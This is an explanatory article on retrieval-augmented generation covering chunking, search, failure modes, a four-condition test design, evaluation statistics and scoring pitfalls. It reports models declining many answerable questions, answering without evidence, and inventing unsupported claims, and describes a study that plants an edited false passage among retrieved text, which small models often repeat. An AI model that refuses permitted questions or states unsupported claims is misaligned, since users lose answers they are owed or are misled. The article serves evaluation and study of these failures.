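# Input Length and Retrieval Choices in Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Effects on the Reliability of Language Model Answers

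## How a retrieval pipeline decides what the model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and places the results in the input of a language model, which writes an answer from them. The method suits questions about information that was not in the model's training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes uses in medicine, law, finance and programming.

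A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can answer from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, or from its input, which is everything sent with the request, such as instructions, the question and documents. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its models, calls the knowledge in the weights parametric memory and attributes most false answers to missing, incorrect or poor input.

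Models process text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, though the count for the same text varies between models. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, with an input limit of 922,000.

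*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved five or ten of them per question during training. The model read each passage separately, together with the question. It could read only a tiny fraction of the collection, so the pipeline had to select passages. Now that context windows can hold whole books, it is an open question whether a system that works with a single document still needs to select passages at all.

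### From document to prompt

Suppose an analyst has the 100-page annual report of an invented company, Harrow Pumps, and wants to know how much it spent on research and development in 2025. A table on page 63 gives the figure, $48 million, with $41 million for 2024 in the next column. The chair's letter on page 12 mentions a plan to spend $55 million in 2026. Page 80 gives one division's research spending, $19 million.

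Before the analyst types anything, software cuts the report into chunks, the pieces that it will store and retrieve as units. The simplest method is to make every chunk the same length, often with some overlap between neighbours. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used windows of 256 tokens, which turned 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks. Windows of that length without overlap would divide the Harrow report into about 270 chunks. Because the cuts depend only on length, one may separate the table on page 63 from its column headings, leaving a chunk that contains "48" and "41" without the year for each. Tang and colleagues describe alternatives, such as having a language model choose the points where the subject changes, but these usually need an extra pass over the whole collection. The rest of the example treats each page as one chunk to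 keep the arithmetic simple.

Next comes embedding. A neural network converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts on related matters towards similar vectors. When the question arrives, the software embeds that too and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. In the system of Lewis and colleagues the probability of choosing chunk z for question x is

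p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the chunk's vector, q(x) is the question's, and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The k chunks with the highest scores are the top-k. Because the software computes the chunk vectors once and stores them, this search is fast even over millions of chunks. It is also coarse, since each page's vector was complete before anybody asked the question. Pages 12, 63 and 80 all concern research spending, and their scores may be close.

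An older kind of search, typically BM25, matches exact words. It misses pages that phrase the same idea differently, such as one that says "R&D" throughout, but Tang and colleagues consider it often safer for identifiers and proper names. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. Some pipelines then add a re-ranker, a slower model that scores each initial result against the question and reorders or trims the list.

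The software then assembles the prompt, a single text that joins the instructions, the selected pages and the question. In one of their prompts, Banerjee and colleagues numbered every line of the supplied text and instructed the model to answer only from that text, list the lines that supported the answer, and reply "NA" if the text did not contain the answer. In the last step, generation, the model produces the answer token by token. For the Harrow question, it can draw on the prompt and anything it learned about the company in training.

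The designer fixes the order of steps in that sequence. Tang and colleagues use "agentic" only for systems in which the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. These systems use the same underlying stages.

### Four possible inputs

A model answering a question about a document could receive the question alone, the page with the answer, the top few pages from the search, or the whole document. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings on a benchmark of 15,000 human-written questions over 5,859 real PDF files. The files average 63.6 pages and 44,700 tokens, and the sizes below use the resulting rate of about 700 tokens a page. The costs use OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens.

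| Input | Text from the Harrow report | Tokens, roughly | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | none | 20 | under $0.001 |
| Right page | page 63 | 700 | $0.007 |
| Top three pages | the three best-scoring pages, with or without page 63 | 2,100 | $0.02 |
| All pages | the whole report | 70,000 | $0.70 |

The whole report takes up less than 8% of GPT-6 Astra's input limit, so length alone does not rule it out. Sending it costs over thirty times as much as sending three pages, but OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input, so a repeat question about the same report costs about seven cents. These figures are for plain text. Sourati and colleagues supplied pages as images, and with GPT-5.4 their prompts containing only the right pages averaged 2,931 tokens.

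In practice, a pipeline cannot give the model only the right page, because that requires already knowing where the answer is. Researchers can do this in experiments because human annotators have marked the relevant passages, which are called gold evidence. Giving a model only gold evidence measures how well it can answer when search is perfect and there is no irrelevant text. Gold pages make up a very small part of most documents, with a median share of 1.7% of pages in VELD-QA, so a model given the whole document receives mostly irrelevant text.

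### What counts as a reliable answer

Reliability here means that the answer is correct, that the supplied text supports it, and that the model declines when the supplied text lacks the answer. Even in ordinary cases, one of these properties can hold while another fails.

A model given only the question might answer $48 million because its training data included a news story about Harrow Pumps. That answer is correct, but nothing in the input supports it. If page 63 contains a misprint, a model that copies it gives a false answer that the input supports. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often answers are correct but unsupported by scoring each answer alone and then together with its cited lines. In one of their tests on long inputs, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 28% of questions correctly but only 8% correctly with the right citation, while the figures for GLM-5.2 were 79%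 and 73%. Tang and colleagues point out that even when the citation is right, the model may have attached it to something it learned in training. They say that showing the answer depends on the passage requires removing or contradicting the passage and checking whether the answer changes.

A system can decline questions it should answer or answer questions it should decline, and it can reduce one error by committing more of the other. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark, therefore reports a Correct Abstention Rate on unanswerable questions alongside an Answerable Attempt Rate, and keeps Answer Accuracy separate from both. It also counts denying the question's premise as a way of declining. If the analyst wrongly assumes that Harrow closed a plant and asks why, the useful reply is that the plant did not close. Training can target several of these faults together. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues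 (2026) rewarded a model both for extracting the evidence behind its answers and for abstaining when the evidence was insufficient.

An average score can hide how often models decline answerable questions. Banerjee and colleagues asked models 50 questions about research papers, 12 of them unanswerable, and gave them either passages retrieved from a pool of eleven papers or all eleven papers in full. The models declined 24–40% of the answerable questions when given retrieved passages and 13–18% when given the full papers. The overall scores were still similar because frequent declining earned credit on the 12 unanswerable questions. The percentages are imprecise, since each of the 38 answerable questions changes the rate by almost three points, but the same offsetting would occur at any sample size.

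### Three ways to fail

The search may miss the evidence the model needs. If the search for the Harrow question returns pages 12, 31 and 80, which don't contain the 2025 total, the model can't find it by reading more carefully. Models often answer anyway. In one case in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a model was asked about a company's fundraising. The retrieved text had information about the company in 2018 but nothing about its fundraising, and the model answered when it should have declined.

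The model may also fail to use evidence in its input, or misread it. For example, it may have page 63 but report $41 million from the wrong column. Other text may also mislead it into answering $55 million, the chair's plan for 2026.

How often each happens varies widely by model. Sourati and colleagues tested 1,039 questions about tables and complex page layouts, and the top three retrieved pages included all the gold pages for 886 of them. On those 886, two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra were 1.9 to 4.2 points less accurate with the retrieved pages than with the gold pages. On the rest, where at least one gold page was missing, they were 35 to 39 points less accurate. Most of the accuracy these models lost with retrieved pages was therefore due to pages the search had missed. But most of their errors were not due to search, since they scored only 80 to 82% on the whole test, charts included,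 even with the gold pages. Two older Google models lost much more accuracy even when the retrieved pages included every gold page. Compared with gold pages alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

The extra pages probably interfered in those Gemini errors, though the errors look like plain misreading. The same models did better on the gold pages alone, with the same prompt and image resolution. Misreading and being misled overlap, and it is seldom possible to tell from one wrong answer which occurred. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) therefore separates missing evidence from any loss that remains when the evidence is in the input. Researchers can check directly against annotations whether the evidence was there, but they need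 a matched comparison to measure the remaining loss.

Misleading text does the clearest harm when it looks like an answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited a genuine passage to support a wrong answer and placed it among other retrieved passages. Three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were instructed to abstain when appropriate. They did so reliably when the evidence was missing. When the edited passage was included, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, about a quarter of all cases. Such an instruction makes the model check whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, and a false passage can be sufficient. The result covers only small models.

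### The identity behind the trade-offs

A short formula connects these failures to the choices a builder makes:

P(correct) = P(evidence present) × P(correct given present) + P(evidence absent) × P(correct given absent)

It is the law of total probability, so it holds for any pipeline once "present" has a fixed meaning. When an answer depends on several passages, "present" here means that all of them are included, which can be much rarer than including at least one. On questions that combine facts from different news articles, the top ten chunks in Banerjee and colleagues' search included at least one gold fact for 82% of questions and all of them for 19%.

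The four inputs give this formula different values. With the question alone, the evidence is always absent, so only the last factor matters. The right page and the whole report both always include the evidence, but they differ in how much other text surrounds it, so P(correct given present) depends on the input as well as the model. The top three pages fall in between. Passing more pages raises the chance that page 63 is among them but may lower the chance that the model uses it properly.

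*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses a similar split. It multiplies the probability that search succeeds by the probability that the model then answers correctly, and it has a separate term for answering from memory without a search. The product leaves out cases where the search fails but the model still answers correctly. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

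Suppose the evidence is present 85% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time with it and 20% without it. Accuracy is then 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. Each extra percentage point of coverage adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because the model is 60 points more accurate with the evidence than without it. Better search therefore helps less when the model already knows the answers or reads poorly. The gain may be smaller in practice, since the questions that search misses are not a random sample. For example, one of the page-search models that Sourati and colleagues tested placed 85.2% of gold pages in its top three when the evidence was on one page, and 70.0% when it spanned two or more.

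The formula covers only correctness. If the answer must also be supported by the supplied text, the second product is zero, because text without the evidence cannot support the answer. When the evidence is missing, the only remaining question is whether the model declines to answer or invents something.

The formula also can't separate search errors from reading errors when only the final score is known. For example, a pipeline with perfect search and a model that reads correctly 71% of the time has the same accuracy as the one above, but working on its search would not raise that accuracy.

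## Testing a pipeline so that search errors and reading errors can be told apart

A tester can distinguish the two pipelines that both score 71% by giving each model the right pages directly. In the first, where search misses the evidence for 15% of questions, accuracy should rise to about 80%, so better search could add up to nine points. In the second, where search already finds the evidence for every question, accuracy stays at 71%.

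### Running the same questions four times

In the full test, the tester asks the same model each question under four conditions: with no source text (closed-book answering), with the gold evidence, with the top retrieved sections and with the whole document. All the answers are scored the same way. For the Harrow report, the tester writes questions an analyst might ask and notes the correct answer to each and the page that holds it. This marking takes most of the labour, and if a marked page lacks a fact the question needs, the model will look worse with gold evidence than it is.

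Only the supplied text should change between runs. The one exception is closed-book answering, which needs a different prompt because an instruction to answer only from the text would make the model decline every question. The tester also logs the chunks the search returned. When two conditions supply identical text, their scores should agree, which provides a simple check on the software. In Sourati and colleagues' chart questions, the gap between the gold-page and retrieved-page conditions disappeared when both supplied the same single page.

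Two subtractions summarise the results:

selection cost = accuracy with gold evidence − accuracy with the top retrieved sections

length cost = accuracy with gold evidence − accuracy with the full document

Selection cost lumps together missed evidence and distraction. The search log splits it:

selection cost = P(evidence missed) × loss when missed + P(evidence found) × loss when found

In the first pipeline above, that is 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 0 = 9 points, all due to search. Sourati and colleagues used the same split to separate missed pages from interference.

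A large collection has no single whole document to give a model, and a substitute can make the comparison with search unfair. For questions about news, Banerjee and colleagues gave models the articles that held the evidence plus 20 others, while their search had to cover all 609 articles. They warn that the gap between those conditions partly reflects the difficulty of finding the right article, so it does not measure how well models read long inputs.

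### From patterns of answers to a diagnosis

Each question produces a pattern of right and wrong answers. The table gives the commonest patterns and their likeliest causes.

| Question alone | Gold evidence | Top retrieved sections | Full document | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | The pipeline works on this question |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model may have known the answer already, so the question says little about search |
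| Wrong | Right | Wrong, evidence missing | Right | Search missed the evidence |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, evidence included | Right | Distractors interfered |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Length hurt |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, evidence included | Wrong | Extra text hurts this model, whether search picked it or not |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot do the task, or the marking is faulty |
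| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The marked evidence is probably incomplete |
| Right | Wrong | Either | Either | The model misread the supplied text, or the text overrode a correct memory |

The pattern of right and wrong answers on one question is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly under every condition, so the supplied text has no effect. It would still be right with gold evidence and wrong with retrieved sections on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions, and each of those would look like a search error or a distraction. The opposite pattern would also occur on 16% of questions. A tester should therefore compare the count of each pattern with the count of its opposite and treat only the excess as an effect.

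*MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 7,560 questions, tests models under three conditions: the question alone, the question with one gold chunk, and the question with five chunks that mix gold with irrelevant text. GPT-4o scored 46% on the question alone, 91% with the gold chunk and 87% with the mixture. "Noise vulnerability" is the paper's term for cases where a model is right with the gold chunk but wrong with the mixture. In one case, a model with the gold chunk gave the correct premiere date of a television series, January 19, 2018. With the mixture, it gave only the dates of the show's run, starting on January 15, which came from a neighbouring passage.

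The label "noise vulnerability" becomes misleading when Park and colleagues apply it to real search results. With a single retrieved chunk, GPT-4o's noise vulnerability was 36% with one search model and 15% with a better one. But a single chunk either holds the evidence or doesn't, which leaves no room for distraction in the usual sense. The weaker search model put a relevant chunk first for only 43% of questions, compared with 79% for the better one, so most of the measured vulnerability must be missed evidence. The table above therefore has separate rows for evidence missing and evidence included.

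If the model answers correctly both from the question alone and with page 63, the four conditions also can't show whether it used the page or ignored it. *RAG-Stress* (2026) addresses this by running each question twice more, once with a passage that supports the true answer and once with a copy edited to support a chosen wrong answer. The two passages differ only in the statement that holds the answer. The model's answer will change between these runs if it reads the passage, but not if it answers from memory.

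### Asking for the evidence along with the answer

An easier way to check whether a model used its sources is to make it cite them. In Banerjee and colleagues' joint score, a response counts as right only if its answer is correct and it lists the numbers of the supporting lines.

In their example, a character called Stuart mentions having been vegan for years, in a single sentence hidden at line 1,284 of a long book extract. The question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Brandade is a dish of salt cod, so the answer is Stuart. Under ordinary scoring, "Stuart" earns full marks even if the model guessed the name or picked it up elsewhere in the extract. Under the joint score, the model must return both "Stuart" and 1284. The scheme records whether the answer is right, whether the evidence is right, and whether both are.

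Scoring only the answers can hide missing evidence. On 50 questions that each needed facts from several news articles, with the relevant articles supplied in full, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly but both answered correctly and cited all the right lines on only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. Banerjee and colleagues found that models routinely gave the correct answer while citing only one of the facts it depended on, so someone checking the citations would find only part of the support for the answer.

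The joint score also has weaknesses. The Brandade citation doesn't show that the model worked only from the text, because line 1,284 doesn't mention fish and the model had to supply that from memory. The strict rule for the news questions requires the model to cite every marked line but doesn't penalize extra lines, so a model that cited half the document would pass easily. It also depends on complete marking. In a separate test on research papers, about 44% of citations in one setup pointed to titles or abstracts, which the marking excluded even where an abstract restated the answer. After Banerjee and colleagues barred such citations and marked the gaps between retrieved paragraphs, evidence scores rose by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1.

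The joint score can mislead when comparing conditions that give the model different inputs. With four retrieved passages, GPT-5's joint score on the news questions was 34%, although the search had found all the needed facts for only 14% of them. This is probably because the score only requires the model to cite facts that appear in its input, so a high score is easier to get when the search misses some. The joint score can compare models that read the same input, but comparing retrieved passages with full documents requires a fixed list of needed facts, with any missing fact counted as a failure.

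Asking for citations also changes the answers. With the full articles, it raised Sonnet 4.5's answer accuracy by 14 points and lowered that of Nemotron, a smaller open-weight model, by 27. A tester who wants both measurements should use the same prompt in all four conditions, to avoid comparing cited answers in one with uncited answers in another.

### How many questions the test needs

Accuracy on a test is an estimate, because another set of equally good questions would have given a different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of that variation, for answers marked right or wrong:

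SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 60% accuracy on 38 questions, which is the number of answerable ones in the research-paper test of Banerjee and colleagues, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 38) = 0.079, or about 8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 44% to 76%.

Comparing two conditions is harder, since both estimates vary. Suppose accuracy is 60% with retrieved sections and 65% with the full document, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each condition uses its own questions, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

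n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

so each condition needs roughly 1,500 questions. Halving the difference to be detected would take four times as many.

Running the same questions under both conditions, called pairing, reduces the number of questions needed. Some questions are hard under any condition, and with separate sets one condition may get more of them by chance. Pairing removes this source of error because each question is compared with itself, and only questions whose result changes contribute to the difference. If the full document turns 10% of answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, accuracy still rises by 5 points, but the variance of the difference is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, compared with 0.4675 for separate samples. The test then needs about 460 questions.

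How far it falls in practice depends on how often results change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), about half the unpaired variance. By this rule of thumb, the example needs about 750 questions. Wang compared different models, whereas a pipeline test compares one model on different inputs. The saving is probably greater when comparing five passages with ten, and smaller when comparing closed-book answers with answers from gold evidence, where many results change.

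Asking each question several times and averaging the scores helps further, because it reduces the variation between runs. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, two models at 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging can't make up for a narrow set of questions, though, because even a hundred runs on 38 questions measure performance only on those 38.

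Asking several questions about the same document, by contrast, makes a test less precise than its number of questions suggests. If a model can't read one badly scanned report, it fails every question about that report, so ten such questions carry less information than ten about separate reports. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Leaving out some sources of variation seems to be common. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

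Small tests therefore support fewer conclusions than readers may draw from their tables. On 38 questions, a 13-point gap is a difference of five questions. Even if only those five answers changed, all in the same direction, a sign test, which treats each change as a coin toss, gives a 1 in 16 probability of so one-sided a result by chance. On 38 questions, Banerjee and colleagues found that full papers scored 5 to 13 points higher than the better of two layouts for retrieved passages, depending on the model, and up to 22 points higher than the worse one. Full papers scored higher with all five models they tested, but this agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests would be, because the models answered the same questions. They used 200 questions when they repeated the comparison with open-weight models.

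Testing many settings also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four conditions make six possible comparisons, and six independent comparisons at a 5% false-alarm rate have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such tests, includes a re-analysis of a public comparison of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

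In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments on the order and number of documents in the input, where published findings conflict. The choice of questions was a major source of variation, and small question sets could mask or exaggerate an ordering effect. To address this, they draw many random subsets of different sizes, look for the size at which the trends settle, and then use a fixed set of that size. This takes some computing, but it bases the sample size on the data at hand instead of a guess.

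Many experiments on ordering place a known gold passage at chosen positions among other passages, which guarantees that the evidence is there. When Gabín and colleagues instead used passages retrieved by a real search, the effects of order and input size depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model, and conclusions from the idealised setups did not always hold. The gold condition gives an upper limit for diagnosis, but the test also needs the retrieved condition because the gold condition doesn't predict how a setting will behave when search is imperfect.

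### Scores that mislead

Even a large, paired test can mislead if the score does not measure what its name suggests. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, and also ran the questions with no retrieved text. On faithfulness, which is meant to show whether an answer agrees with its sources, the five search methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the answers written with no sources scored 0.978.

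Bal and Puhan call that result an artefact. The software they used looks for claims that contradict the supplied text, so it cannot find any when no text is supplied. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have concluded that the search should be switched off, but a second score, for whether the answer addressed the question, fell to 0.287 without sources, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 with them.

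A different definition of faithfulness would have reversed the ranking. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, so any claim made without sources scores zero. The framework was an early attempt to score search and reading separately without running several conditions. One model splits the answer and the reference answer into single claims, then checks each claim against the other answer and each retrieved chunk.

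For the Harrow question, the pipeline retrieves pages 12, 63 and 80. The reference answer contains two claims, that the company spent $48 million in 2025 and that this was up from $41 million. The model replies that the company spent $48 million, that it plans to spend $55 million in 2026, and that the increase paid for a new laboratory, which no page mentions.

| Measure (Ru and colleagues) | What it counts | Harrow example |
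|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Reference claims found in the retrieved text | 2 of 2 |
| Context precision | Retrieved chunks holding a reference claim | 1 of 3 |
| Context utilisation | Retrieved reference claims that the answer used | 1 of 2 |
| Faithfulness | Answer's claims that the retrieved text supports | 2 of 3 |
| Noise sensitivity | Answer's claims that are in the retrieved text but not the reference | 1 of 3 |
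| Hallucination | Answer's claims found in neither | 1 of 3 |

A seventh measure, self-knowledge, covers correct claims that no chunk supports, and here it is zero. The search found the information needed, but the model left out half of what it was given and invented a laboratory. The example also shows a flaw in the scoring, which counts the plan for 2026 as an error because the reference answer doesn't mention it, even though the plan is true and page 12 supports it. Ru and colleagues compared their scores with people's preferences within 280 pairs of answers and found that they matched more closely than scores from earlier frameworks.

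Simpler scoring methods also make errors. Exact matching, which looks for the reference answer word for word, marks "$48m" wrong when the reference is "48 million dollars". It can also credit answers that contradict themselves. In the television example, the response that Park and colleagues credited as right gave the premiere date but also said the show had started airing four days earlier. Word-overlap scores, which give partial credit for shared words, are lower when a correct answer includes an explanation. For example, a correct ten-word reply to a yes-or-no question scores 0.18 if the reference is just "yes".

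Many researchers have another model grade the answers. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-5, which gave 0, 0.5 or 1 after reading the question, the reference answers and the response. Across all 50 of their research-paper questions, GPT-5.5 scored higher with full papers than with retrieved passages grouped by paper when GPT-5 graded the answers (0.53 against 0.49), but lower when they were scored by word overlap (0.38 against 0.42). Gaps this small could be noise on 50 questions, but a reader who saw only one set of scores would not know that the ranking depended on the scorer.

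A judge's mistakes do more damage when they differ between conditions. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%. The errors nearly cancel, and a true difference of 5 points between conditions shrinks only to 4.25. But if the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers when they are long and fluent, as closed-book answers may be, that condition scores four points higher for the same true accuracy. A judge from the same model family as the system it grades is a particular worry. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o-mini for both jobs and list this among their limitations, and Gabín and colleagues trace discrepancies in an earlier industry study partly to its reliance on model-based judges.

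People usually check the judge by grading a random sample of answers from each condition, then use the judge's estimated error rates to correct the results. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect. Fifty answers at 60% accuracy include only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of those, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of almost 7 points. An error of that size alone would shift the corrected accuracy by about 3 points, more than half of the 5-point difference the test is meant to detect.

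## Answering with and without retrieved text

A builder has to decide whether to search at all before choosing how much text to supply. Comparing a model's closed-book accuracy with its accuracy when given the top retrieved sections shows which works better for that model on one set of questions. The result may not carry over to other questions, because the difference combines two opposite effects. Retrieved text supplies answers the model lacks, but it also draws the model away from answers it would have got right alone.

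### Gain and harm in one formula

To separate the effects, a tester asks every question without any text and sorts the questions into "known", where the model was right, and "unknown", where it was wrong. The same questions then go to the model with retrieved text. If K is the share of known questions, c the percentage of unknown questions that the text corrects, and l the percentage of known questions that the model now gets wrong, then

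net gain = (1 − K) × c − K × l

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval corrects half of its wrong answers but spoils a tenth of its right ones. Accuracy then rises by 0.40 × 50 − 0.60 × 10 = 14 percentage points. On an easier set where the model already answers 90% correctly, the same pipeline with the same two rates changes accuracy by 0.10 × 50 − 0.90 × 10 = −4 points. Retrieval breaks even when K = c / (c + l), where K is the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieval, c is the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and l is the share of right answers that it spoils. With these rates, K is 83%.

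How often models keep their correct answers and fix their wrong ones depends on how relevant the retrieved material is. *M4-RAG* (2025), a test that combines images with questions in many languages, grouped its results by relevance. With the least relevant material, models kept only 40–60% of the answers they had got right without retrieval. With the most relevant, they kept 95–100% of those answers and corrected 80–90% of their errors.

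Random changes between runs inflate both rates but cancel on average in the net figure, so the net figure is more reliable than either rate.

### Five small models and 1,000 questions

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, applied this split to five models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Small models are cheap and can run on a user's own device, and retrieval looks like a natural way to make up for what they don't know. Pandey tested the models on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. There were four conditions: no text, BM25 search, dense search (the embedding method) and an "oracle" passage. For the oracle condition, Pandey looked in the same collection of 500,000 passages for one that contained the reference answer, and placed it first. Such a passage existed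 for 756 questions, and the main results cover only those.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Questions | Text supplied | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Known | Dense search | 0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known | Oracle passage | 0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Unknown | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | Dense search | 0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
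| Unknown | Oracle passage | 0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Share of questions known | | 1.3 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |

The smallest model knew only 11 answers, so its upper rows mean little. The 7B model kept 48.8% of its known answers with dense search, a loss of 51.2%. Its net gains are

dense search: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points

oracle passage: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 points

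Dense search also lowered the scores of the 1.5B model by 1.6 points and the 3B model by 1.9. With oracle passages, the formula gives those two models gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points, so the net harm came from this search, not from supplying text in general. The 7B model's known share was 18.5%, above its break-even point of 13.5% with dense search.

Pandey concludes that small models struggle to use retrieved text, rather than to find it. Part of the argument is that models below 7B lost about as many known answers with oracle passages as with search results, so adding any text seemed to cause the losses. The figures support this less strongly than the wording suggests. Oracle passages preserved 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 points more of the known answers than search results did at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Only the 7B difference was statistically significant, but the smaller models had fewer known questions, which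 made a difference harder to detect.

Pandey also classified the 2,588 wrong answers that models gave with oracle passages. The most common type was an answer that had no meaningful overlap with the passage. These made up 61% of the 7B model's failures and a larger share of the smaller models' failures. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model replied that it was "a large body of water". Another 24% of the 7B model's failures were refusals.

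The wording of the prompt made little difference. On 200 questions with dense search, the 3B model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped. It scored 19.5% without retrieved text. Pandey tested the fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, on only 200 Natural Questions and with no oracle condition. It scored 24.0% without retrieved text and 16.5–17.5% with three search methods, including a combination of BM25 and dense search.

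### What the experiment measured

These scores are very low, and much of the reason is how the test was set up. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia. Pandey reports that dense search placed the answer in its top five passages for 16.3% of questions. That average appears to include a third question set, PopQA, for which the search found no answers and which Pandey left out of the evaluation. The rates for the two sets used are 28.2% and 20.8%, or 24.5% together. By either figure, the models were given passages without the answer for at least three questions in four, and by default they were instructed to answer from those passages.

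The oracle passages do not necessarily support the answers, because a passage qualified if it contained the answer string. For the Jutland question, a passage about a cyclist born in Denmark would qualify, and a model would be right to refuse to answer from it. The coverage figure suggests that this happened often. A 2% sample of Wikipedia would include the article behind a question about one time in fifty, yet Pandey found a qualifying passage for 75.6% of the questions. Other articles do repeat well-known facts, but probably not for three-quarters of the questions. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages moved the results by a point at most. That check would reveal little if most of the remaining passages had the same fault.

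Exact matching lowered the scores further. The 3B model's reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" counted as wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Counting such replies as correct would raise the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching may also have penalised retrieval more than closed-book answering, since supplied text can lead to longer replies that begin "According to the context".

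Compression is a less likely explanation. Pandey stored the weights of the four smaller models at 4 bits each, which saves memory and loses some precision. But Llama-3.1-8B ran at 16 bits and also did worse with retrieval, and in other experiments models compressed to 4 bits gained a great deal from retrieval.

### Small models that gain

In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) tested models at 4-bit precision on questions from 13 domains, each with its own document collection. For BioASQ, a set of expert-written biomedical questions, the collection was about 58 million abstracts of research papers. They chose passages with a stronger search than Pandey's, followed by a re-ranker. Llama-3.2-1B has a seventh of the parameters of Pandey's 7B model, and its recall on BioASQ rose from 0.26 without passages to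 0.52 with them. Recall here is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

Another model also graded the answers, and the next table shows its scores.

| Questions | 1B alone | 1B with retrieval | 8B alone | 8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Trivia (SearchQA) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Film plots (ParaphraseRC) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
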